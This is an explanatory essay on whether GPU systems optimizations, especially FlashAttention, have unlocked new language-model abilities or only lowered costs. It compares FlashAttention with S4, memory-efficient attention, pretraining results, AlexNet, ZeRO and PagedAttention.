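# Could systems optimizations found by AI unlock new model abilities, as FlashAttention did?

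## What does it mean for a systems optimization to cross a capability threshold?

A large language model consists of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for combining them with an input. During training, a developer runs the procedure on an enormous amount of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights. When users later send prompts, the model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training and generation both run on graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar accelerator chips, and both are expensive enough that engineers work hard to make the same arithmetic run faster. A systems optimization does this by changing the programs that carry out the computation, or how they use memory, while leaving the model's mathematics the same apart from rounding.

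Systems optimizations usually make models cheaper or faster to run. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) described a faster way to compute attention, the step in which a model relates the tokens of its input to one another, and credited it with abilities that earlier models of the same type had lacked. AI systems now write code of this kind. Whether the optimizations they find are likely to give models new abilities too, or only to make existing ones cheaper, depends on what the code does inside a chip and on what counts as a new ability.

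### Kernels, compilers and schedulers

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a GPU. It loads its inputs from the chip's memory, computes, and writes the result back. A compiler turns the developer's high-level code into kernels, and can fuse several operations into one kernel so that the GPU loads the data and writes it back only once. A scheduler assigns jobs to machines and sets when they run.

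Reflection, an American AI company, described using all three in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Beam has 501.3 billion weights and uses 23.4 billion of them to process each token. Its first phase of training ran on 6,144 Nvidia GPUs for 21.9 days. The team used FlashAttention-4, a successor to the 2022 program, for attention, and a compiler fused the small element-by-element operations. Reflection's own scheduler matched jobs to the layout of the machines, so that the chips exchanging the most data were in the same rack, connected by the fastest links.

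One repair from that run is an example of an ordinary optimization. The kernel for normalization, a minor step that rescales numbers between layers, occupied so many of each chip's processors that the kernels for moving data between chips had to wait. The engineers swapped in another implementation of normalization, which made every training step take 10% less time without changing the model's mathematics.

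### Memory-bound and compute-bound work

Much of the room for such gains comes from the way a GPU stores data. The A100, which Dao and colleagues used for their tests, has 40 to 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory that can move data at 1.5 to 2 terabytes a second. It also has a little memory on the chip, 192 kilobytes for each of its 108 processors, with an estimated speed of 19 terabytes a second. This on-chip memory is about ten times as fast but a few thousand times smaller. A large model's weights have to be stored in the high-bandwidth memory, and the chip fetches them from there piece by piece.

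Three quantities bound any computation, as a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook, How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines*, sets out: how fast the chip does arithmetic, how fast it moves data, and how much it can hold. The first two fix the running time:

- time for arithmetic = operations to perform ÷ operations per second
- time for data = bytes to move ÷ bytes per second

A chip can usually do arithmetic and move data at the same time, so the slower of the two determines how long a task takes. The task is compute-bound if the arithmetic takes longer and memory-bound if moving the data does. A task's arithmetic intensity is the number of operations it performs per byte moved, and every chip has a break-even intensity at which the arithmetic and the data movement take equally long. An H100, the Nvidia chip that followed the A100, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations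 and moves 3.35 terabytes a second, so its break-even intensity is about 295 operations per byte. Below that, some of its arithmetic units sit idle.

Which side of this line a model's work falls on depends largely on how many tokens the chip processes together. When a chip multiplies a batch of tokens by a large weight matrix, it loads the weights once and uses them for every token, so the intensity roughly equals the number of tokens. About 300 tokens are enough to keep an H100 busy. Training and reading a long prompt easily exceed that number, but generating an answer does not, because each token depends on the one before it and the chip must go through all the weights again for every new token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with 140 gigabytes of weights and a single user, in which an A100 performs one operation per byte and reaches 0.6% of its peak.

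Companies get around this by serving many users in one batch, but batching helps with only part of the work. Each conversation has its own record of past tokens, which the chip must load separately. During generation, attention therefore still performs only about one operation per byte loaded, however many users share the chip.

The break-even point also differs between chips. It was 156 operations per byte on the A100, so a task at 200 is compute-bound there but memory-bound on an H100, where break-even is higher. *KernelSight-LM* (2026) names this effect as one reason performance is hard to predict across generations. The bottleneck can also move to another part of the chip. Nvidia's B200 multiplies matrices about twice as fast as the H100 but computes exponentials, which attention also needs, no faster. According to *Attn-QAT* (2026), both the exponentials and the multiplications limit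 attention's speed on the B200. A kernel tuned for one generation of chips may therefore need rewriting for the next, which is one reason new optimizations keep becoming possible.

Engineers measure efficiency by utilization, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that a program achieves. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) gives the standard formula for models, which divides the operations per second in the model's own computation by the combined peak rate of all the chips. The training runs in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering training data, averaged 558 trillion operations a second per H100, or 56% utilization. Beam reached 21% in steady pretraining and 7.7% in a later phase with sequences of up to 512,000 tokens. Reflection's count leaves out the arithmetic of attention itself, which was about 2% of the total in pretraining and is presumably a larger share on long sequences, so the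 7.7% figure probably understates the chips' actual utilization.

Utilization limits how much an optimization can speed up a run. If the arithmetic stays the same, a run at 56% utilization can get at most 1.8 times faster on the same chips, and a run at 21% at most 4.8 times. The practical limit is lower, since H100s and B200s usually reach only 80 to 85% of their advertised peak. Memory savings have no such limit, and a better kernel can cut the memory an operation needs by a much larger factor. The difference between saving money and doing something new first appears with these memory savings.

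### A document too long for the memory

Suppose LLaMA 2-13B, a Meta model with 13 billion weights, has to process a short novel of 50,000 tokens on a single H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. The weights take 26 gigabytes. The model also stores intermediate values for each token, called the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for every new word. The formula in How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* gives a cache of about 0.8 megabytes per token, or 41 gigabytes for the novel. The weights and cache together take 67 gigabytes, so they fit on the H100.

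Textbook attention, however, also needs a table with a score for every pair of tokens. For 50,000 tokens, the table has 2.5 billion entries and takes 5 gigabytes. A single layer of this model has forty attention heads, each with its own table, so a program that stores them all at once needs 200 gigabytes and runs out of memory before the model produces a word.

An engineer then writes a kernel that, like FlashAttention, processes the table in small blocks in on-chip memory and never stores the whole table. This change can have three effects, which are easy to confuse.

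**The same result costs less.** The model could already read a two-page letter. It now does so faster, and gives the same answer.

**A computation comes within a feasibility limit.** A feasibility limit is a bound on memory, time, latency or money beyond which nobody attempts a computation. Here the limit was memory, and the novel now fits within it.

**A model does a task that none did before.** A model can fit the novel into memory without understanding it. If it was never trained on long texts, it may lose track of the story after a few pages, and its developer may have to train it further on long sequences, which the same kernel makes practical. If the resulting model can connect a detail in the last chapter with one in the first, and no comparable model could before, the optimization has crossed a capability threshold. Only this effect counts as a crossing here.

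The word "comparable" matters because a task that fails with an error may still be feasible with a different method or more hardware. An engineer could have processed the forty heads one after another, or spread the work over several chips. For a 100,000-token novel, the cache alone takes 82 gigabytes. That is more than an H100 holds, and a faster attention kernel won't help, but the cache fits on a B200, which has 180 gigabytes. SemiAnalysis's *B200 vs H100* comparison lists hourly rates at specialized cloud providers of $2.07 for the B200 and $1.55 for the H100, so avoiding this limit costs 52 cents more an hour. If a slightly larger budget would also have removed a limit, removing it is weak evidence that an optimization unlocked an ability.

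Developers can reinvest the money that an optimization saves. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish an access effect, by which a given level of performance takes less investment, from a performance effect, by which a given investment buys more performance. They write performance as *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)), where *f*ₕ turns an investment *i* in dollars into operations and *f*ₐ turns operations into performance. In this scheme, a faster software kernel behaves like a cheaper chip because it provides more operations per dollar with the same performance per operation. Pilz and colleagues also distinguish performance, a direct measure such as the error rate on unseen text, from capabilities, the problems that a model can solve. Performance improves continuously with investment, while capabilities may appear abruptly and are harder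 to predict.

A saving can lead to a new ability if developers reinvest it in a larger training run. An article in ACM Queue attributes part of the success of the Transformer, the design behind most language models, to its efficient use of parallel hardware, which made training affordable and let developers scale up their models. A reinvested saving counts as a crossing here only if the developer would not have paid for the larger run at the old price and the resulting model did something new. Without these conditions, the term would cover all of efficiency engineering.

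### What counts as a systems optimization

A change counts as a systems optimization if the old and new programs, given the same weights and input, produce outputs that agree up to rounding. The block-by-block kernel passes this test because it computes exact attention, with a score for every pair of tokens. Later LLaMA models make room for long inputs like the 100,000-token novel in another way, by letting several attention heads share one set of cached values. If LLaMA 2-13B kept 8 sets instead of 40, its cache for the novel would shrink from 82 gigabytes to about 16 and fit easily on an H100. But that would be a different model, which somebody would have to train, so the change is one of architecture. Better training data and training methods may well unlock abilities too, but they fail the test for the same reason, so those abilities can't be credited to a kernel.

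Sparse attention is a borderline case, but it falls outside the definition. It saves work by skipping some pairs of tokens, so its outputs differ from those of exact attention, even though its kernel often closely resembles an exact one. Dao and colleagues built a sparse version alongside their exact algorithm and labelled it approximate. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, makes the same distinction. Results obtained with sparse attention are therefore at best indirect evidence about exact kernels.

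Lower precision is harder to classify, because "apart from rounding" can cover both small and large errors. Most of Beam's arithmetic used 16-bit numbers. Reflection kept the model's final layer in that format during pretraining and saw no instability, but moved it to 32 bits for reinforcement learning, where the extra precision helped to reduce the mismatch between the program that trained the model and the one that generated its answers. Rounding at 16 bits is therefore usually harmless, but not always. *Attn-QAT* goes down to 4 bits in its attention kernel, and trains the model to tolerate the coarser numbers. A reasonable rule is that lower precision counts as a systems optimization as long as the existing weights still work. If the model has to be retrained to tolerate it, the gain comes partly from the training method.

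In practice the two sides also influence each other. Early versions of Beam used attention heads of size 256. When Reflection moved to newer chips, it found an error in FlashAttention-4 at that size. It switched to size 128, which more kernels supported, after measuring no loss of quality. The available kernels therefore helped determine the head size, which is part of the architecture rather than a systems optimization. An optimization may therefore contribute to a new ability indirectly, by making an architecture practical to train, and this contribution is much harder to trace than the removal of a memory error.

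### The same phrase in safety frameworks

AI companies use "capability threshold" in another sense in their safety frameworks, the documents in which they commit to precautions. There it means a level of dangerous ability, for example in helping someone build a biological weapon, at which stronger safeguards are required. A model can cross a threshold in one sense without crossing one in the other. The ability to connect the first chapter of a novel with the last may be new but harmless, while the second company to reach a dangerous level has crossed a safety threshold without doing anything new. Cheaper computation makes the second case more common even if it never unlocks an ability, since, as Pilz and colleagues argue, it lets more developers train models with dangerous capabilities that only the largest investors could reach at first.

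The answer affects forecasts of takeoff, a period in which AI progress speeds up sharply because AI systems do AI research. If the kernels and schedulers that AI systems write only lower costs, a forecaster can treat them as a multiplier on computing power. Utilization limits how large that multiplier can get on a given chip. If some of them also make new abilities possible, a forecast that uses only the multiplier will be too low.

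## Did FlashAttention cross a capability threshold?

FlashAttention removed a memory limit, but it is much less clear that it gave Transformers a new ability. Dao and colleagues credited it with "entirely new capabilities" because Transformers using it were the first to do better than chance on Path-X and Path-256, two versions of a visual puzzle. However, a different kind of model had already solved Path-X, and later experiments suggest that Transformers had failed at it mainly because of how researchers trained them.

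### How the algorithm works

In attention, every token has three vectors of *d* numbers: a query, a key and a value. The program compares each token's query with every token's key to get a score, turns the scores into weights, and averages the values using those weights. For a sequence of *N* tokens the vectors form three matrices, Q, K and V, and the computation has three steps:

- S = QKᵀ, the *N* × *N* table of scores
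- P = softmax(S), which replaces each score *s* by *e*ˢ and divides by the total of its row, so that the weights in a row add up to 1
- O = PV, the weighted averages

A textbook program writes S to the GPU's high-bandwidth memory, reads it back to compute P, writes P, and reads that back to compute O. In GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, *N* is 1,024 and *d* is 64, so S and P are each sixteen times as large as Q. The program spends much of its time moving these two tables, although neither is part of the result.

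The softmax makes the tables hard to avoid. Each weight depends on the total of its row, so the program seems to need every score in the row before it can compute any weight. To prevent overflow, programs also subtract the row's largest score before exponentiating, and that score may come last.

FlashAttention gets around this by correcting its totals as it goes:

1. It loads one block of keys and values into on-chip memory.
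2. It takes the queries block by block and computes their scores against those keys without leaving the chip.
3. For each query it keeps two running numbers, the largest score so far (*m*) and the sum of the exponentials relative to that score (*ℓ*). If the new block contains a larger score, the kernel scales down the old sum and the partial output to match.
4. It adds the new block's contribution, writes the updated output to high-bandwidth memory and continues. After the last block of keys, the output is complete.

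If the new block on its own has the maximum *m̃* and the sum *ℓ̃*, the update is:

- *m*_new = max(*m*, *m̃*)
- *ℓ*_new = *e*^(*m* − *m*_new) · *ℓ* + *e*^(*m̃* − *m*_new) · *ℓ̃*

Suppose a query has the scores 2 and 4 in one block and 3 and 6 in the next. After the first block, *m* is 4 and *ℓ* is *e*⁻² + *e*⁰, or about 1.14. The second block alone has a maximum of 6 and a sum of *e*⁻³ + *e*⁰, or about 1.05. The kernel multiplies the old sum by *e*⁻² and adds the new one, which gives 1.20. Computing the sum from all four scores at once gives the same number.

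Training adds a backward pass, in which the program works out how to adjust each weight of the model. This pass needs the table P again, so a standard program keeps it from the forward pass. FlashAttention keeps only the output and the two running numbers for each query, and recomputes the scores block by block from Q and K. This takes more arithmetic, but less time than fetching the table from slow memory would. Dao and colleagues measured both passes on an A100 for attention of the size used in GPT-2 medium, with 64 sequences in a batch:

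| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (billion operations) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Data moved to and from high-bandwidth memory (GB) | 40.3 | 4.4 |
| Running time (ms) | 41.7 | 7.3 |

The new kernel does 13% more arithmetic, moves about a ninth of the data and finishes 5.7 times sooner.

The paper also derives how the number of memory accesses grows, where Θ means "in proportion to" and *M* is the size of the on-chip memory:

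- standard attention: Θ(*Nd* + *N*²)
- FlashAttention: Θ(*N*²*d*²/*M*)

The second formula follows from counting blocks. The keys and values contain about *Nd* numbers, so they fill about *Nd*/*M* blocks. For each block, the kernel goes through all the queries and outputs, which are also about *Nd* numbers, so it moves about *N*²*d*²/*M* numbers in total. With 100 kilobytes of on-chip memory, *M* is about 50,000 16-bit numbers. For *d* = 64, *d*²/*M* is about a twelfth, so the kernel moves roughly a twelfth as much data as the *N*² term requires, apart from constant factors. For *d* = 128, the fraction is about a third, which is consistent with the smaller speed-ups Dao and colleagues measured at that size.

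The FlashAttention paper also proved that no exact attention algorithm can beat this growth rate for every size of on-chip memory. The proof concerns only how data movement grows, so the successors, FlashAttention-2 to FlashAttention-4, could still run faster.

### Memory mattered more than speed

Both formulas still contain *N*², and the amount of arithmetic also grows as *N*², so FlashAttention takes about four times as long to process a text that is twice as long. Apart from the inputs and the output, the kernel stores only a few numbers per token, so the extra memory grows as *N* instead of *N*².

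Each attention head has its own score table, which at 16 bits per score takes 0.54 gigabytes at 16,384 tokens and 8.6 gigabytes at 65,536. Dao and colleagues benchmarked attention with 8 heads and 16 sequences at once on an A100 GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory. Standard attention in PyTorch, a deep-learning library, used 17 gigabytes at 4,096 tokens and ran out of memory at 8,192. FlashAttention used 0.8 gigabytes at 4,096 tokens and 13.4 gigabytes at 65,536.

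FlashAttention's memory saving did far more than its speed-up to make longer inputs feasible. Training the smallest GPT-2 on eight A100s took 2.7 days with FlashAttention, compared with 9.5 days with the HuggingFace library and 4.7 days with Nvidia's better-optimized Megatron-LM, a speed-up of 3.5 and 1.7 times respectively. Because the work of attention grows with the square of the text's length, even running it three times as fast would let a developer use texts only about 1.7 times as long in the same time. In the benchmark, the memory saving made the longest feasible input sixteen times as long, raising it from 4,096 to 65,536 tokens.

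### Longer inputs made models gradually better

Two of the paper's experiments used the longer texts that FlashAttention made room for. The first trained the smallest GPT-2 with longer contexts and measured its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 18 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely tokens.

Megatron-LM and FlashAttention both reached a perplexity of 18.2 with a context of 1,024 tokens. With FlashAttention, doubling the context to 2,048 tokens lowered the perplexity to 17.6, and doubling it again to 4,096 lowered it only to 17.5. The 4,096-token run took 3.6 days, which was still 30% faster than the Megatron-LM run with 1,024 tokens.

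This is what Pilz and colleagues call a performance effect, because the same investment produced a slightly better model. Nothing in the result suggests that the model could do a previously impossible task. A context of 4,096 tokens was probably feasible before FlashAttention, since PyTorch's standard attention could handle that length in the benchmark, though less efficiently.

The second experiment took RoBERTa, a language model that normally reads 512 tokens, and fine-tuned it to classify long documents. One dataset, MIMIC-III, contains discharge summaries from intensive care. The other, ECtHR, contains cases from the European Court of Human Rights, and the model has to name the articles that a state allegedly violated. The scores below are micro-F1, a measure of accuracy for tasks in which a document can have several labels:

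| Tokens read | MIMIC-III | ECtHR |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 52.8 | 72.2 |
| 1,024 | 50.7 | 74.3 |
| 2,048 | 51.7 | 77.1 |
| 4,096 | 54.6 | 78.6 |
| 8,192 | 56.4 | 80.7 |
| 16,384 | 57.1 | 79.2 |

The best results are 4.3 and 8.5 points above those at 512 tokens. The improvement is useful but uneven. On the medical summaries, scores were lower at 1,024 and 2,048 tokens than at 512, and on the court cases, the longest input scored lower than the second longest. Dao and colleagues gave no error ranges for these scores. The model could already classify most of the court cases and got better at it, so this is again an improvement in performance rather than a new ability.

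### A puzzle with 16,384 pixels

The claim of a new ability therefore depends on Path-X and Path-256. Path-X is part of the Long Range Arena, a set of tests that Tay and colleagues published in 2020 to compare models on long inputs. Each Path-X image has 128 × 128 black and white pixels and two marked points, and the model has to decide whether a path connects them. The model receives the image as a sequence of 16,384 tokens, one per pixel, which doesn't indicate that pixel 129 lies directly below pixel 1. Path-256 uses images of 256 × 256 pixels, or 65,536 tokens. Both tests have yes or no answers, so guessing gets 50%.

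With exact FlashAttention, a Transformer reached 61.4% accuracy on Path-X, which is better than chance. The paper's results table marks exact FlashAttention as a failure on Path-256 without giving the reason. The problem was probably time rather than memory. The kernel handled 65,536 tokens in the benchmark, but one forward and backward pass at that length took 9.3 seconds for a single layer's attention, compared with 0.06 seconds for the block-sparse version, which skips most pairs of tokens.

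Block-sparse FlashAttention reached 63.1% on Path-256. Dao and colleagues note that this task has relatively shorter paths, which makes a high score easier to get than on Path-X. Block-sparse attention is also approximate, so the Path-256 score does not strictly count as the result of a systems optimization. On Path-X, where both versions ran, the block-sparse version reached only 56.0%.

According to the paper's introduction, the kernel made the Path-X result possible "solely from using a longer sequence length", but the appendix describes a more elaborate procedure. The team first trained a model for 200 epochs (passes through the training data) on Path-64, a version with 64 × 64 pixels. They then enlarged its position embeddings, the vectors that mark where each pixel is, by copying them across the larger grid, which carried over whatever the model had learned about the layout of an image.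 They trained it on Path-X for 200 epochs, then for 200 more, which added about 4 points. So these Transformers had both a longer input and earlier training on an easier version of the puzzle, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

### S4 had already solved it

About half a year earlier, Gu, Goel and Ré (2021), in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces*, had reported 88% on Path-X. Ré is also a co-author of the FlashAttention paper. Their model, S4, is not a Transformer and has no table of scores. It reads the input one token at a time and keeps a summary of fixed size, the state:

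- new state = A × old state + B × input
- output = C × new state

Here A, B and C are matrices. During training, S4 computes the same function by convolution, which lets it process the whole sequence in parallel. Its memory use grows only linearly with input length.

How well the state retains distant inputs depends on the matrix A. Models with a random A do badly. Replacing it with a matrix that earlier work had derived for remembering a signal over time raised accuracy on a simple test with handwritten digits from 60% to 98%. But the first model to use these matrices needed so much memory and computation that Gu and colleagues called it infeasible in practice. They found a way to write A as the sum of two simpler matrices, which made the model up to 30 times faster and reduced its memory use by a factor of up to 400.

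Efficiency thus did help S4 unlock Path-X, but the gain came from redesigning the model rather than from writing a faster program for an existing one. A better algorithm for an architecture can apparently help more with this kind of task than a better kernel.

### The memory saving was not new either

The memory saving also had a predecessor. In December 2021, *Self-attention Does Not Need O(n^2) Memory* (Rabe and Staats, 2021) described an exact attention algorithm that processes keys and values in chunks, uses the same running maximum, and recomputes intermediate results in the backward pass. Rabe and Staats tested it with a single attention head on a TPUv3, a Google accelerator chip with 16 gigabytes of memory. At 16,384 tokens, the extra memory for computing gradients fell from 2 gigabytes to 64 megabytes. Standard attention ran out of memory at 65,536 tokens, while the new algorithm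 worked up to about a million.

Rabe and Staats's algorithm saved memory but not time. It was 35% slower than standard attention at computing gradients for 16,384 tokens. Rabe and Staats suggest that standard attention already balances arithmetic and data movement well on a TPU, which leaves less to gain from moving less data. Dao and colleagues note that Rabe and Staats minimized peak memory use, while FlashAttention minimizes how much data moves to and from memory. FlashAttention also updates a single copy of the output, while the earlier algorithm keeps a temporary output for each chunk and combines them at the end.

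Rabe and Staats trained a translation model with their algorithm and got nearly the same accuracy as with standard attention. They did not test it on Path-X, so nobody knows whether it would have been enough for a Transformer to beat chance there. But they did show, six months before FlashAttention, that exact attention on inputs of this length fits in one chip's memory.

### Training made the larger difference

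Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023) provided the strongest evidence against the original claim in *Never Train from Scratch*. They suspected that Transformers did badly on the Long Range Arena because researchers started from random weights and trained only on the labels, whereas real language models are first trained on raw text. They took the benchmark's own Transformer configuration and pretrained it on the same images by hiding half the pixels and training the model to fill them in. They then trained it to predict whether a path connects the two points.

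Pretraining raised accuracy on Path-X from chance to 87.7%, and a different pretraining task, predicting each next pixel, raised it to 88.1%. Extra training time does not explain the gain. After the equivalent of two days on four GPUs, a model trained from scratch was still at 52% or less, even on its training images. A model given one day of pretraining and one day of training on the labels reached at least 78%.

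Transformers could also improve without pretraining. A somewhat larger one reached 84.7% when trained from scratch with rotary position encoding, which marks a token's place by rotating its query and key. Amos and colleagues changed both the size and the encoding, so it is unclear which helped more.

| Model and training | Path-X | Path-256 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Transformers | chance or out of memory | chance or out of memory |
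| FlashAttention, after Path-64 (Dao and colleagues) | 61.4% | failed |
| Block-sparse FlashAttention, after Path-64 (Dao and colleagues) | 56.0% | 63.1% |
| Benchmark-size Transformer, pretrained on the task's images (Amos and colleagues) | 88% | not reported |
| Larger rotary Transformer, from scratch (Amos and colleagues) | 84.7% | infeasible |
| Larger rotary Transformer, pretrained (Amos and colleagues) | 93.0% | infeasible |
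| S4, from scratch | 88%, later 96.4% | 67.8% |
| S4, pretrained (Amos and colleagues) | 96.9% | 87.1% |

Amos and colleagues also used the FlashAttention kernel, so their results don't show whether a Transformer could have learned Path-X without an efficient kernel. Even with it, they found that full attention over 16,384 tokens required too much compute, so they cut the sequence into four blocks of 4,096 tokens and let each block attend only to itself and its neighbours. With neighbours on both sides, this keeps ten of the sixteen possible pairs of blocks. But with the kernel in place, a change in training raised accuracy from chance to 88%, a far larger gain than the 11 points above chance in the original FlashAttention paper.

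The same team also tested how much S4 depended on its carefully chosen starting matrices. With random starting values and no pretraining, S4 reached 73.6% on Path-X instead of 96.4%. Pretraining raised the random version to 91.1%. So both kinds of model needed a good starting point, which could come from design or from data, as well as the ability to process the long input.

### What long context windows needed besides

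Path-X is a small artificial puzzle. A language model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, matters much more in practice, and the case that FlashAttention crossed a capability threshold is stronger there. *Not All Attention Is Equal* reports that several production systems accept 128,000 tokens. At that length, the score table of a single head would take about 34 gigabytes, so exact attention is hardly practical unless the program avoids storing the table.

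That alone does not give a model a long context window. A survey by Huang, Xu and colleagues (2023), *Advancing Transformer Architecture in Long-Context Large Language Models*, lists several other obstacles, including position encoding. A Transformer has no built-in representation of token order, so its developer must supply each token's position. If the model learns a separate vector for every position, it has none for positions beyond the length it was trained on. For this reason, Dao and colleagues had to repeat RoBERTa's position vectors for the long documents and enlarge those of the Path-64 model.

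Rotary encoding removes the fixed limit. It rotates the query at position *i* and the key at position *j* by angles proportional to *i* and *j*, so position affects the score only through the distance *j* − *i*. The formula works at any distance, but a model may still do worse at distances absent from its training data. Huang and colleagues note that developers pretrain language models mostly on short texts, and they devote a branch of their survey to encodings that extend better to longer ones. A faster kernel makes training on long texts faster but doesn't change the encoding.

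FlashAttention doesn't shrink the KV cache, which outgrew an H100 in the example of the 100,000-token novel, because the model needs the keys and values themselves, not only the scores. The remedy mentioned in that example, sharing cached values among several heads, is called grouped-query attention. *Not All Attention Is Equal* rates it as slightly less expressive than full attention.

Developers can split a text that is too long for one chip across several. In Ring Attention, each chip holds part of the sequence, and the chips pass blocks of keys and values around while they compute. *Not All Attention Is Equal* describes this communication as fully overlapped with the computation, so in principle the chips lose no time waiting. Like FlashAttention, Ring Attention relies on a property of the softmax that lets a program process the keys in blocks and merge the partial results exactly. In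 this respect, the mathematics behind FlashAttention contributed more to long contexts than the FlashAttention kernel alone did.

FlashAttention's running time still grows quadratically with sequence length. In the original benchmark, it rose about sixteenfold, from 0.59 to 9.3 seconds, when the sequence length quadrupled from 16,384 to 65,536 tokens. Even in 2023, with the kernel available, Amos and colleagues marked Path-256 as computationally infeasible for their Transformers. Large companies can pay for long contexts that a university group can't afford, so their limit is financial.

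### Necessary, sufficient or early

FlashAttention was clearly not sufficient for success on Path-X, and it was probably not strictly necessary, even for a Transformer. The benchmark's configuration has four layers with eight heads each, and storing one score table for every head takes 17 gigabytes per image. That fits on an A100 if the program processes one image at a time, although training would be slow. Amos and colleagues also record the plain Transformer's original Path-X result as chance accuracy, not a memory failure. Approximate methods such as Linformer, which never store the full table, had failed on Path-X too, so memory can't have been the only thing that held Transformers back.

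For Path-256, the same tables would take 275 gigabytes, more than three of the largest A100s can hold together. A Transformer did need a way to avoid storing them on this task, but the exact kernel alone did not raise its accuracy above chance.

FlashAttention produced the first Transformer to beat chance on Path-X, with help from the training on Path-64. Whether that counts as crossing a capability threshold depends on whether only other Transformers are comparable. There is a case for comparing only Transformers, since companies have scaled them up the most and an ability that only S4 has may not carry over to them. But S4 was a general sequence model that took the same pixels as input, and it had already reached 88%. If crossing a threshold requires that no comparable model had done the task before, FlashAttention did not cross one on Path-X.

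FlashAttention was closer to necessary for long contexts in language models. These required an exact method that avoided the score table, but Rabe and Staats's method could have served. In Dao and colleagues' comparison, that method runs at about the speed of standard attention or slightly slower, while FlashAttention is two to four times faster. Without FlashAttention, the attention part of long-context training would have taken perhaps two to four times as long, and some developers would have settled for shorter texts. FlashAttention also sped up work on short texts, so even developers who used only those had a reason to adopt the memory saving.

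FlashAttention therefore probably came months, or a few years at most, before others would have produced something similar. Dao and colleagues trace the block-by-block softmax to a 2018 paper by Milakov and Gimelshein. After publishing their first draft, Rabe and Staats found that Jang and colleagues had described part of the same method in 2019 as a way to save memory bandwidth, without discussing how much memory it could save. By the time Rabe and Staats revised their paper, other programmers had rewritten their algorithm for two popular libraries. Rabe and Staats thought the field had simply overlooked the trick. Its main ingredients had been in print for about three years before anyone used them to make long exact attention practical.

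## How often have other hand-made efficiency gains unlocked new abilities?

Judging by the best-known cases, other hand-made efficiency gains have rarely unlocked new abilities. The GPU code behind AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has the strongest claim to having done so, but it also needed a large dataset and a large network. Mamba's kernel made a new architecture practical, but Transformers could already do most of what that architecture could. ZeRO mainly made large models cheaper to train, and PagedAttention mainly made them cheaper to serve. FlashAttention's three successors made attention faster, but their developers never tested whether this gave models new abilities.

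### AlexNet's convolution code

In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) trained AlexNet, a convolutional network with 60 million weights, to sort 1.3 million photos into 1,000 categories. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image to detect edges, textures and eventually whole objects. The design dated from the 1980s, but a network this large needed more arithmetic than an ordinary processor could do in a reasonable time. Krizhevsky wrote GPU kernels for the convolutions and split the network across two gaming cards, because each had only 3 gigabytes of memory. Training took five to six days.

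The network's five best guesses did not include the right label for 17.0% of the 2010 test images (18.9% according to the abstract on the conference's website). In the 2012 ImageNet contest, a version of the network had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which used hand-designed image features.

Training time was the limit here. If the code had been ten times slower, each training run would have taken nearly two months, and developing a network takes many runs. Whether the fall in errors was a new ability or a large improvement in an old one is partly a matter of definition. It seems fair to count it as a new ability, since no earlier system came close and competitors soon gave up the older methods.

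More hardware would probably have produced the same result before long. Krizhevsky and colleagues expected that faster GPUs and bigger datasets would be enough to improve their results. A Swiss group under Dan Cireșan had also already won a traffic-sign recognition contest in 2011 with convolutional networks trained on GPUs. Krizhevsky's code may therefore have brought the breakthrough forward by only a year or two. Nvidia later supplied convolution kernels in its own library, cuDNN, so researchers no longer had to write them.

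### ZeRO and the memory needed for training

Training a model takes much more memory than running it. With the common Adam method and 16-bit arithmetic, each weight needs 16 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient (the direction in which to adjust it) and 12 for the optimizer state (a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages). The 13-billion-weight LLaMA model in the earlier example would therefore need 208 gigabytes, plus memory for intermediate results, while an H100 has 80 gigabytes.

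In ordinary data-parallel training, every GPU processes different text but stores the same 208 gigabytes. ZeRO, which Microsoft researchers published in 2019, removes the duplication by giving each GPU only a share to store. It can do this in three stages. With eight GPUs, the memory needed on each one falls as follows:

| What the GPUs divide among themselves | Memory per GPU |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 208 GB |
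| Optimizer state | 72 GB |
| Optimizer state and gradients | 49 GB |
| Optimizer state, gradients and weights | 26 GB |

The first two stages add no communication between GPUs. Dividing the weights increases communication by about 50%, because each GPU has to fetch the weights it lacks from the others. ZeRO leaves the updates to the model unchanged apart from rounding, so it counts as a systems optimization.

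ZeRO eased a memory limit by a larger factor than most kernels could, but developers could already get around that limit with model parallelism, which divides the calculation within each layer among GPUs. Nvidia's Megatron-LM used this method for language models in 2019. Microsoft used ZeRO to train Turing-NLG, a 17-billion-weight model that was the largest published language model in early 2020. But the striking new ability of that year was GPT-3's learning of a task from a few examples in its prompt, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 with model parallelism. ZeRO's lasting effect was to make training large models easier and cheaper. Developers can use it largely without changing the model's code, which they usually have to rewrite for model parallelism, and PyTorch now includes a version of ZeRO.

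### PagedAttention and the memory needed for serving

The length of a model's answer isn't known in advance, so before 2023, programs that serve models typically reserved an unbroken stretch of memory for each conversation, large enough for the longest one they allowed. If the LLaMA model accepts 4,096 tokens, each reservation takes 3.4 gigabytes. The weights leave 54 gigabytes free on an H100, enough for 16 conversations. If the average conversation is 1,000 tokens, about three quarters of the reserved memory stays empty.

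PagedAttention, the method behind the serving program vLLM, divides the KV cache into small blocks that can lie anywhere in memory. vLLM keeps a table of where each conversation's blocks are and assigns a new block only when the last one is full. The same H100 then has room for about 65 conversations. *Not All Attention Is Equal* notes that the attention computation remains exact.

Larger batches raise throughput, though not quite in proportion, because attention must still load each conversation's cache separately. The vLLM team reported two to four times the throughput of earlier systems at the same latency.

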